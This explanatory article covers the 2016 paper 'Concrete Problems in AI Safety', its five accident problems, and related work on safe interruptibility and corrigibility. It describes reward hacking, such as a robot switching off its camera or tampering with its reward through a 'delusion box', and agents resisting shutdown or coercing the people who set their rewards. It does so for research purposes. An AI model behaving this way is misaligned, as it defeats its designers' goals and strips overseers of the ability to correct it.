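# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and its influence on research at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind

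## AI safety and the three labs before June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor system design. It describes five research problems, including how to keep a robot from breaking things as it pursues a goal and how a program should handle data unlike anything in its training. It suggests experiments on each problem but reports none of its own.

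The paper's title page lists Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, a Google research group that worked on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). John Schulman was at OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory then six months old. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, and Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. Nobody from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was an author, though its co-founder Shane Legg and its researcher Laurent Orseau gave detailed comments on the paper. To judge what the paper changed at these three laboratories, we first need to know what their researchers believed and worked on before it appeared.

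### Examples, rewards and objectives

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by training on data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. One way to build a program that plays Tetris, the falling-blocks game, is supervised learning. An engineer collects positions from good players' games, labels each with the move the player made, and trains the program to predict that move. Spam filters and image classifiers work the same way, with different labels.

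In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying moves, without being told which ones are right. After each move, it observes how the board changes and receives a number called the reward, perhaps one point for every completed line. Over many games, its policy, the rule it uses to choose moves, shifts toward moves that bring more reward. Later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones, so training pushes the agent toward a high expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

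That sum is the agent's objective function, the formula a system is trained to maximise. For the supervised player, it might be the share of moves predicted correctly. Amodei told Conn that a speech recogniser's objective depends on how many words it gets right, and that the objective of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, depends on the probability of winning. Anything the designer leaves out of the formula has no effect on training.

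Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) cites a 2013 case in which an agent playing Tetris learned to pause the game forever, because a paused game is never lost. Someone could have predicted this without a computer, by reasoning that if losing is bad and the pause button works, pausing is a way to avoid losing. Such a prediction is conceptual work, which defines, classifies or argues without reporting a new experiment. The Tetris case is a demonstration, because a real system behaved this way. The argument can extend to machines that nobody has built, but a doubter can reject one of its premises. The demonstration leaves no doubt that the behaviour can happen, though only in one small program that may have little in common with the machines people worry about.

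### Two literatures that seldom met

Amodei told Conn that he and his co-authors wanted their work to fall between two bodies of writing. One was abstract and came mostly from outside machine learning. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had warned for years about machines more capable than people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the longest treatment of the subject.

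The argument about the off switch is typical of this literature. Suppose an agent's objective function omits something people care about, and its operators notice and try to shut it down. The agent would collect no more reward once it was off, so a capable enough agent would do better by its own objective if it stopped them. This holds for almost any objective, even if the designer intended nothing hostile. MIRI's researchers called the property they wanted instead "corrigibility". MIRI (2016) describes a corrigible agent as one that recognises it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to define part of this mathematically with "utility indifference", a construction under which the agent has nothing to gain by causing or preventing a change to its goals.

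Earlier work had already described some of the 2016 paper's problems in rougher form. Amodei and colleagues trace their problem of side effects to an informal discussion of "low impact agents" that Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, posted in 2012. In reward hacking, a system scores well while defeating its designer's purpose. They call this a generalisation of "wireheading", an older name for an agent tampering with its own reward. They complained that MIRI's work stayed "at a more philosophical level" and had little to do with modern machine learning.

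The other literature was technical and scattered. One strand dealt with safe exploration. A reinforcement-learning agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and a robot helicopter that tries the wrong one can crash. Researchers had proposed risk-sensitive methods, which train for the worst case instead of the average or penalise variance in the results. Other methods confined the agent to situations from which it could always return. By 2015 this work filled a long survey article, and Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. However, few of the methods had been tried with the new deep networks, and Amodei and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with them.

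A second strand, on robustness, concerned systems whose data in use differs from their training data. Suppose an input x turns up with frequency p₀(x) in training and p\*(x) in use. If only these frequencies change and the right answer for each input stays the same, an engineer can multiply the weight of each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" objects to relying on this method because the assumption about unchanged answers can't be tested without labelled data from the new setting, and because the weights vary wildly when the two distributions differ greatly.

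Amodei told Conn that these strands of research developed without reference to one another and were often tied to a single application. Much of the work was also old. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had published a "call to arms" in 1994, asking the field to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, though they had classical planning programs in mind. In Google's announcement of the 2016 paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that the field "has already thought quite a bit about most of these problems". It would therefore be a mistake to credit the paper with every later study of robustness or exploration, since research on both was already under way.

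### Overpopulation on Mars

Many machine-learning researchers regarded the abstract literature as a distraction. Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and was struck by how often speakers insisted that discussion should keep to short-term matters. Yet when they described their own research, they raised questions of control, transparency and bias, which seemed to Conn to apply to advanced systems as well. This is one observer's impression, and it doesn't show what share of researchers held this view.

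Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu (where Amodei had worked before Google), said in February 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison, from an interview available as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, was widely remembered. Ng said that people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars centuries from now, but that it would still have been unproductive to start on the problem in 2015. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, three months before the paper appeared. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he added that he did not object to other people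 forming committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. He was more worried about job losses.

The Mars remark contains two claims, that dangerous AI is very far off and that no useful work is possible in the meantime. Nobody could settle the first in 2016. The second was much easier to challenge, because a single worthwhile experiment on an existing system would count against it. Amodei and colleagues challenged only the second. They also conceded a point to the sceptics, citing the critics Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence for the view that talk of extreme scenarios becomes speculative and imprecise.

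Researchers who doubted that human-level AI was near were not always hostile to safety research. Legg had long estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, used to think him "pretty crazy" for it. Both still signed the open letter of January 2015.

### The letter, and what the labs had done

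The letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in the first days of 2015, as Stop Killer Robots recounts. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included over 70 scientists and safety researchers; thousands more people signed later. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It calls for research to make AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and ends by saying there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". An attached document gave examples from law, economics, ethics and computer science, including a fairly short discussion of the kind of accidents that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addresses.

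The signatures matter more than the wording for judging later influence. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Orseau and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and was research director of OpenAI by the end of the year. Steinhardt and Christiano, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, also signed, and one of the Institute's grants later supported Christiano's work on the paper. Seventeen months before the paper, senior people with ties to these laboratories had publicly agreed that the subject deserved research, though signing did not commit them to doing any.

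DeepMind's interest in AI safety went back further. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to do practically any cognitive task a person can. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, their first investor. In 2011 Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. DeepMind's leaders were therefore worried about AI before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published in 2016, but whether the paper affected the kind of research they funded is an open question.

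On 1 June 2016, about three weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, MIRI announced "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau of DeepMind had written with Armstrong, who held posts at both Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. The paper examines how being switched off affects what an agent learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. An attempted delivery is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

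Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, its policy still approaches the one that would be best if no interruption ever came again. Whether an agent qualifies depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next situation. This target does not change if an operator forces a worse action in s′. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced shutdown lowers the estimate and the agent learns to avoid places where shutdowns happen. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible after a small change that makes its update use an action drawn from the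 agent's own uninterrupted policy. The guarantee requires the probability of interruption to start below one and rise toward it, because otherwise the agent may never explore enough to learn the task.

Orseau and Armstrong's paper is rigorous conceptual work, with definitions and proofs but no experiments. It assumes that the reward function is correct, and its authors did not know whether methods that search directly over policies could get the same guarantee. Still, it restated a worry from Bostrom's literature for familiar reinforcement learning algorithms. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written the day Google announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Krakovna (2016) called the Google paper a milestone and part of a trend, following "on the heels of" Orseau and Armstrong's.

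By June 2016, OpenAI had stated a concern about AI safety but little else. In its founding statement of December 2015, Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" (OpenAI, 2015). They promised open publication but named no safety problem to work on. Schulman was among the founding members. If the 2016 paper gave any of the three laboratories a technical programme that it had lacked, that laboratory was most likely OpenAI.

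There is less evidence about Google Brain. Several Google researchers had signed the letter. Three of the paper's six authors worked in the group, and they thank their colleagues there for encouraging them to publish.

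## The five problems as the paper defines them

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where a design goes wrong. Some accidents come from a wrong objective function that scores harmful behaviour highest, so even a system that learned perfectly from unlimited data would arrive at that behaviour. In other cases, the designer has the right objective, or a way of checking it such as asking a person to inspect the work, but it is too expensive to use often, and the system draws wrong conclusions from the few judgements it receives. The remaining accidents come from faults in learning. The objective is correct, but the system acts on too little data, poorly chosen data or a model too crude for its surroundings.

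"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups the five problems by their source. Side effects and reward hacking come from having the wrong objective, scalable oversight concerns objectives that are too expensive to evaluate frequently, and safe exploration and distributional shift concern bad behavior during learning. In her summary, Krakovna treated the last two categories as problems of extrapolation, either from limited information about the objective or from limited training data.

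"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a side effect). It is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera (reward hacking). It throws out a mobile phone with the sweet wrappers because nobody has time to check every item (a failure of oversight). It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet to find out what happens (unsafe exploration), and it scrubs an office with methods it learned in a factory (distributional shift).

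Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and spent much of their space reviewing it. They found less on side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, scalable oversight. For these problems they called their aim "more exploratory", meaning that they wanted to define each problem better and suggest remedies they had not fully worked out. They thought there might be less earlier work because an agent in a small, simple world has little to break, and because it may take a fairly sophisticated agent to hack its reward in a dangerous way. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), acknowledged, as Google's did, that many of the problems "are not new". Any new questions the paper gave researchers were most likely about side effects, reward hacking and oversight.

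*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, groups the problems differently. It uses small test worlds laid out on a grid, each with a visible reward function R and a hidden function R\* that measures what the designers really want. It classes side effects and reward hacking as specification problems, because R and R\* differ, and safe exploration and distributional shift as robustness problems, because the two functions are the same. The researchers left out scalable oversight because they found it hard to pose on a grid.

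In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real incidents and concluded that the classification neglects everyday engineering mistakes and the people a system affects. The 2016 paper's definition of an accident mentions "other machine learning-related implementation errors", but none of the five problems is about them.

### Side effects

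Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The objective function gives everything except the box a weight of zero, so training favours any amount of damage that makes the delivery slightly faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot may then scrape a wall or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance.

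Each designer could deal with side effects separately, but Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to look for a general solution. Side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They are also bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

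Their main proposal is an impact regulariser, an extra term in the objective function that penalises change to the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, later wrote the general form as

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the resulting situation, b is a baseline situation, d measures how far apart s′ and b are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Since d does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, the balance between r and β has to. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

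The simplest baseline for the penalty is the initial state s_0, which gives a penalty of d(s_i, s_0), the distance between s_0 and the present state s_i. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive", because the agent would then resist changes from any source, including other people. They prefer to compare the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null, in which a robot might stand still. The penalty then excludes changes that would have happened anyway.

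A delivery problem shows the difference. An agent earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 5 steps and breaks a vase, while a detour takes 9 steps and breaks nothing. Someone in the building is about to move a chair, and the agent can prevent this by taking 2 extra steps. The penalty subtracts 5 points for each change it counts, and moving the parcel doesn't count.

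| Plan | No penalty | Penalty for distance from the start | Penalty for distance from the passive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | **5** | −5 | 0 |
| Direct route, and stop the person | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Detour | 1 | −4 | **1** |
| Detour, and stop the person | −1 | **−1** | −6 |
| Stay put | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Only stop the person | −2 | −2 | −7 |

With no penalty, the agent breaks the vase. With the starting-state penalty, it takes the detour but also stops the person from moving the chair, because 2 steps reduce its reward by less than the penalty of 5 for a changed room. With the passive baseline, the agent isn't penalized for the moved chair, which would have moved anyway, but it would be penalized for interfering. It therefore takes the detour and leaves the person alone.

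The result depends on the numbers, so the designer has to set the task reward and the penalty together. If the penalty for each change were 3 instead of 5, an agent under the starting-state penalty would stop the person (2 steps to avoid a penalty of 3) and still break the vase (avoiding that penalty of 3 would take 4 extra steps). If the penalty of 5 also applied to the parcel's own move, the detour would score −4 under the passive baseline, and the agent would do best to stay put.

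The passive baseline also has faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which they call "offsetting". Amodei and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always passive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They suggest replacing inaction with a policy already known to be safe, even if it does the job poorly, and improving from there. The distance measure also depends on how a programmer represents the room. A spinning fan can be represented as a constant object or as one that never stops changing.

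Later researchers kept the approach but changed parts of it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces it from the 2016 paper to penalties on what an agent makes unreachable or unattainable. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is still often a world in which the agent does nothing.

A designer could also have the system learn the penalty instead of writing it by hand. The system would train on many tasks, with separate parameters for the task and for side effects, and engineers would transfer only the side-effect parameters to a new task. If the penalty had worked for painting robots, engineers might then have some assurance that it would work for cleaning robots.

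Another idea is to penalise influence, so that the robot avoids even carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge and two colleagues, defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Amodei and colleagues replace the sensor readings with the agent's future state, S′. Empowerment is then the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing the actions A, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would have more if it had the key. Researchers usually reward empowerment to encourage exploration, but here the designer would subtract it from the reward.

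Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, regardless of how large the effects are. An agent that can either press a button or leave it alone has two actions, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the button cuts the power to a million homes, the empowerment is one bit, the same as if it switched off a desk lamp. Suppose another agent can make sixteen harmless gestures, and someone nearby writes down each one. Theiwritten record identifies the gesture exactly, so the empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen actions. A penalty on empowerment would therefore be larger for the gestures than for the blackout. It could also reward an agent for smashing a vase now, since that removes the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues still thought the measure worth refining, because its simple formula captures something general about influence.

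Amodei and colleagues also suggested that an agent could try to learn what people want and avoid harming their interests, since a side effect that everyone likes is not a problem. But they thought practical systems were a long way from a rich enough model of those interests. Alternatively, the agent could remain uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Leike and colleagues point out that this method needs a cautious policy to fall back on, and that choosing one is much like choosing a baseline.

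As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues propose a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past a lot of vases that don't affect its reward. The vases would be in new places in every episode so that the agent couldn't memorise a safe path. If a penalty worked there, researchers could try it in richer settings, and eventually in applications it had not been trained on.

### Reward hacking

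A side effect comes from something the objective function leaves out. In reward hacking, the objective function has an easy solution that its designer did not think of. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes to clean. Training does not penalise either behaviour as cheating, because it evaluates behaviour only by the objective function.

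Amodei and colleagues mention a real case in which a circuit that was meant to keep time became a radio. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published the experiment in 2002, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it more fully in *AI Finds A Way*. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best-scoring designs, and left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. A design scored points for producing any measurable signal, and more for the right frequency and a steady rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but its output fluctuated wildly on an oscilloscope. It was using the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, too short a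 time for the radio waves to look unsteady.

The radio is a physical demonstration, published fourteen years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It hurt nobody, and it came from an evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but it shows that a search can exploit a feature of the room that the engineers had never considered part of the problem.

One could put such cases down to careless designers. Amodei and colleagues argue instead that they have general causes, and list six:

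- Partially observed goals. The designer wants a clean office but can reward only what the robot's camera shows, so the robot can change the picture instead of the office. In theory some reward based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations would always be equivalent to the true objective. In practice it is often far too complicated to use.
- Complicated systems. A larger program has more bugs, and an agent with more strategies has more ways to reach them. Players had already found a sequence of moves in a Super Mario game that makes the console run arbitrary code.
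- Abstract rewards. To reward tidiness, a designer may have to train a neural network to recognise it. Researchers can construct inputs that fool such networks completely, and an agent in search of reward may come upon similar ones.
- Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it when someone optimises for it. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may be a good guide to how much it has cleaned, until the designer rewards bleach use and the robot pours it down the drain.
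- Feedback loops. If a website prints popular advertisements in larger type, people click on them more, which makes the type larger still. A brief burst of interest can turn into permanent dominance, and clicks no longer show which advertisement is useful.
- Environmental embedding. Textbooks treat the reward as something that arrives from outside, but some sensor or chip has to compute it, and an agent able to reach the chip could set the number itself. This is the older problem of wireheading. If the reward comes from a person, the agent has a reason to coerce that person.

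These causes call for different remedies, and most of the ten that Amodei and colleagues suggest address only part of the problem. Capping the reward removes the incentive to exploit a bug worth a billion points, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that earns only the ordinary score for a clean room. The designer can combine several rewards, for instance by taking the lower of a camera's score and a floor sensor's, so that the agent has to fool both, though a single trick may be enough to do that.

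Other remedies protect the reward from the agent's influence. The designer can train a reward function in advance and then freeze it, but can't correct it later. If the agent plans ahead with a model of its environment, the designer can base the reward on the agent's plans. A plan to overwrite the reward function can then be penalised before the agent carries it out, after which a penalty would come too late. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who does not want to become an addict, even though they would enjoy the drug after taking it. Ordinary security engineering can also help, by testing the code or isolating the reward in a part of the computer the agent can't reach, though engineers will not find every bug.

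The most ambitious remedy makes the reward function an agent too. It would search for situations that the first agent rates highly but a human rates poorly, to find weaknesses before the first agent exploits them. The reward agent would have to be more powerful than the first, in a sense that Amodei and colleagues call "somewhat subtle". They also suggest trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm when an agent uses them, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cause harm elsewhere. They say a full solution seems very difficult.

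The paper's proposed experiment is based on a 2011 thought experiment from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined an ideal agent with a "delusion box" that can rewrite its observations before it receives them. The reward, a number from 0 to 1, is one of these observations, so the agent can set it to 1 permanently. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. The expected reward is at least P if the agent tries to use the box, and at most P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, where the upper limit assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is the better choice if P > 1/(2 − r̄). For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without using the box will use it if it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists.

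This argument is about an agent with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build. Ring and Orseau also argued that an agent whose objective is to gain knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, so the outcome depends on the objective. Amodei and colleagues wanted to study the question in ordinary learning agents. Researchers could attach a delusion box to any existing environment or, better, build environments where one arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light in front of its own camera. They could then test whether a learning method still pursued the outside goal.

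### Scalable oversight

The goal for a cleaning robot may be something like satisfying a user who has spent several hours examining the office. Nobody will do that after every training run, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user smiles or whether any dirt is visible. These signals make the first two problems worse because they can miss the broken vase and the mess under the rug, which a thorough inspection would have caught.

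Amodei and colleagues formalise this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task) but is judged on the reward in all of them. If it sees the reward in 100 of 1,000 episodes, it could learn from those 100 alone, but it would then need about ten times as many episodes to collect as many rewards as an agent that sees every one. The challenge is to use the unscored episodes to learn almost as fast as that agent.

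The most direct way to do this is to train a second model on the 100 scored episodes to predict the reward from what happened, and use its predictions in place of the missing scores, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The agent can also learn from the unscored episodes themselves, because they still show what each action led to. In Q-learning, for example, this helps the agent work out how value passes from one situation to another. The agent might also choose which scores to see. In a video game, it could request the points it got for blowing up the large enemy ship and skip the many frames in which nothing happened.

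Part of the task is to find stand-ins for the reward and learn when to trust them. The cleaning robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Amodei and colleagues argue that this would favour honesty, because a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a less reliable guide to the true reward, and so loses easily obtained information that it needs. The argument depends on an occasional inspection that does look under the rug, since a robot that can fool the inspector as well has no such reason to leave the mess in view.

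Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among agents. An agent at the top makes a few broad decisions, such as "clean the kitchen", and receives a reward only rarely. It passes each job to a sub-agent and rewards it for completing the job. The sub-agent may delegate in turn, down to the agents that control the motors. If cleaning an office takes 10,000 motor commands but only 20 decisions at the top, people only have to judge the 20, and the agents below still get plenty of feedback from the level above. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues note the risk that sub-agents will do things that don't serve the top agent's goal, so the top agent has the same problem with its sub-agents as the designer has with the whole system.

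Raji and Dobbe describe what can happen when a stand-in replaces the real objective. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug changed how doctors treat lung cancer, based on trial results from 55 patients, four of whom had the disease. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning. Semi-supervised learning would not have solved this problem, because it needs some access to the true reward.

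Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a very simple experiment, in which a program balances a pole on a cart and sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes. They expected this to succeed. They proposed moving on to Atari games and then to tasks such as robot walking, where a person would supply the rewards directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments on Atari games and simulated robots that used human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

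### Safe exploration

A common rule for exploration, called epsilon-greedy, is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the cleaning robot always has ten actions to choose from, one of which is to put the wet mop in an outlet. It will pick that action at random about five times in every 1,000 steps. In a video game, such a mistake loses a few points. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration, which follows one plan over a long period, can do more harm than random moves if the plan is bad.

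Engineers usually program responses to known dangers by hand. For example, a robot helicopter switches to a fixed climbing routine when it gets near the ground. This works when the designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, which is much harder for an agent that runs a power grid. Yet it often takes little knowledge to see that an action is dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them.

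Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises. Suppose one way of mopping earns 10 in 99% of attempts and loses 500 in the other 1%, when water reaches an outlet. A slower way always earns 4. The fast method averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so an ordinary agent prefers it. An agent that maximises its worst result chooses the slow method, since 4 is better than −500. So does an agent that must keep the probability of a large loss below one in 1,000. A penalty on variance can have the same effect. The fast method has a variance of about 2,575, so a penalty of 0.001 per unit reduces its value from 4.9 to about 2.3. All these calculations need some estimate of how likely the disaster is, and an agent that has never seen one may have no good basis for that estimate.

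With bounded exploration, the designer doesn't have to decide how bad each possible disaster would be. If even the worst action in some region is recoverable, the agent can try any action there. A small drone high above the ground can experiment with its rotors because a person or another program will have time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can predict whether an action would take it out of the safe region. A related method lets the agent explore as long as a trusted policy could still recover. The drone could dive toward the ground, for example, if the trusted policy could still pull out of the dive. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, though, and an agent explores because its knowledge is incomplete. Designers can reduce the need for exploration by starting from expert demonstrations or by letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, but a simulator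 can't capture every complex situation.

The agent could also ask a person before it does anything risky. This raises the problem of scalable oversight again, because the agent may explore too often for a person to check every action, or too fast for a person to judge them. The agent must be able to tell which actions are dangerous so that it asks only when necessary. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, which is harder for an aircraft than for a cleaning robot.

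A human supervisor may not be watching. Raji and Dobbe discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they "rarely did so" and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the 2016 classification, this looks like a failure of exploration, because the company was using public roads to gather experience for its system. The Board's remedy would lie mostly with the company's management, which I take as a limit on what any of these algorithms can achieve.

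Amodei and colleagues propose a collection of toy environments for research, with many kinds of trap, physical and abstract, that follow enough of a pattern for a careful agent to foresee them. Variety matters because an agent trained in one environment may memorise its particular dangers. The eventual aim was a single agent that could avoid disaster in all of the environments.

### Distributional shift

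A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings does badly in a noisy street, and it may report high confidence in its wrong transcriptions. Several of the 2016 authors had seen this in their own work. They worry most about the overconfidence. A medical system that reports low confidence can pass the case to a doctor, but nobody has a reason to check an error reported with high confidence. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a system trained on data from a distribution p₀ to perform well often on data from another distribution p\*, and to detect when it is performing badly.

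The weights p\*(x)/p₀(x) from the older work on robustness rest on the covariate-shift assumption:

p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x)

Here y is the right answer to input x. Under this assumption the weights give the correct average. If ℓ(x) is the system's expected error on input x, its average error in use is the sum of p\*(x)ℓ(x) over all inputs. This equals the sum of p₀(x) · [p\*(x)/p₀(x)] · ℓ(x). The second sum is a weighted average over the training distribution, from which the engineer already has labelled data.

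Suppose noisy speech makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the recogniser's input in use. A sample of 1,000 training examples then contains about 10 noisy ones. Each of these gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each of the 990 clear ones gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The 10 noisy examples therefore have half the total weight in the estimate, since 10 × 50 and 990 × 0.505 both come to about 500.

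Suppose the recogniser gets 5% of clear recordings and 40% of noisy ones wrong, so that its true error rate in use is 22.5%. Without weights, the estimate from the sample would be about 5.4%, which is far too low. With weights, the estimate is right on average but varies widely by chance. Each noisy recording the recogniser gets wrong adds 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 12.5% if it fails on two of the ten and 32.5% if it fails on six. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, these 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones. Reweighting would not work if the training data contained no noisy speech.

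The assumption that the same input always has the same correct answer can also fail. If a robot's camera shows only a grease stain, a harsh solvent may be right in a factory but wrong in an office. Reweighting the training examples cannot fix this.

Other methods assume less. In one of the paper's examples, y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise v, which is assumed only to average zero for every x. This is enough to identify the weights w\*, which minimize squared error in predicting y even if the distribution of x changes. Amodei and colleagues call such models partially specified and note that economists had developed them much further than machine-learning researchers.

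"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses unsupervised risk estimation, which aims only to estimate how often a system is wrong on new data without labels. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. If every pair agrees on 82% of the questions, each program must be right 90% of the time, because two such programs agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, since something like street noise could mislead all three programs into giving the same wrong answers.

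It is more practical to train on many different kinds of data and hope the system will cope with a new kind. One of the authors had found that this helped with speech. Even then, the system needs to recognise an unfamiliar situation and respond sensibly. It can ask a person, if there is time and it knows what to ask, or follow a cautious policy. An agent that can move can also, for example, go closer to a speaker it can't hear. Amodei and colleagues thought this kind of response was mostly unexplored.

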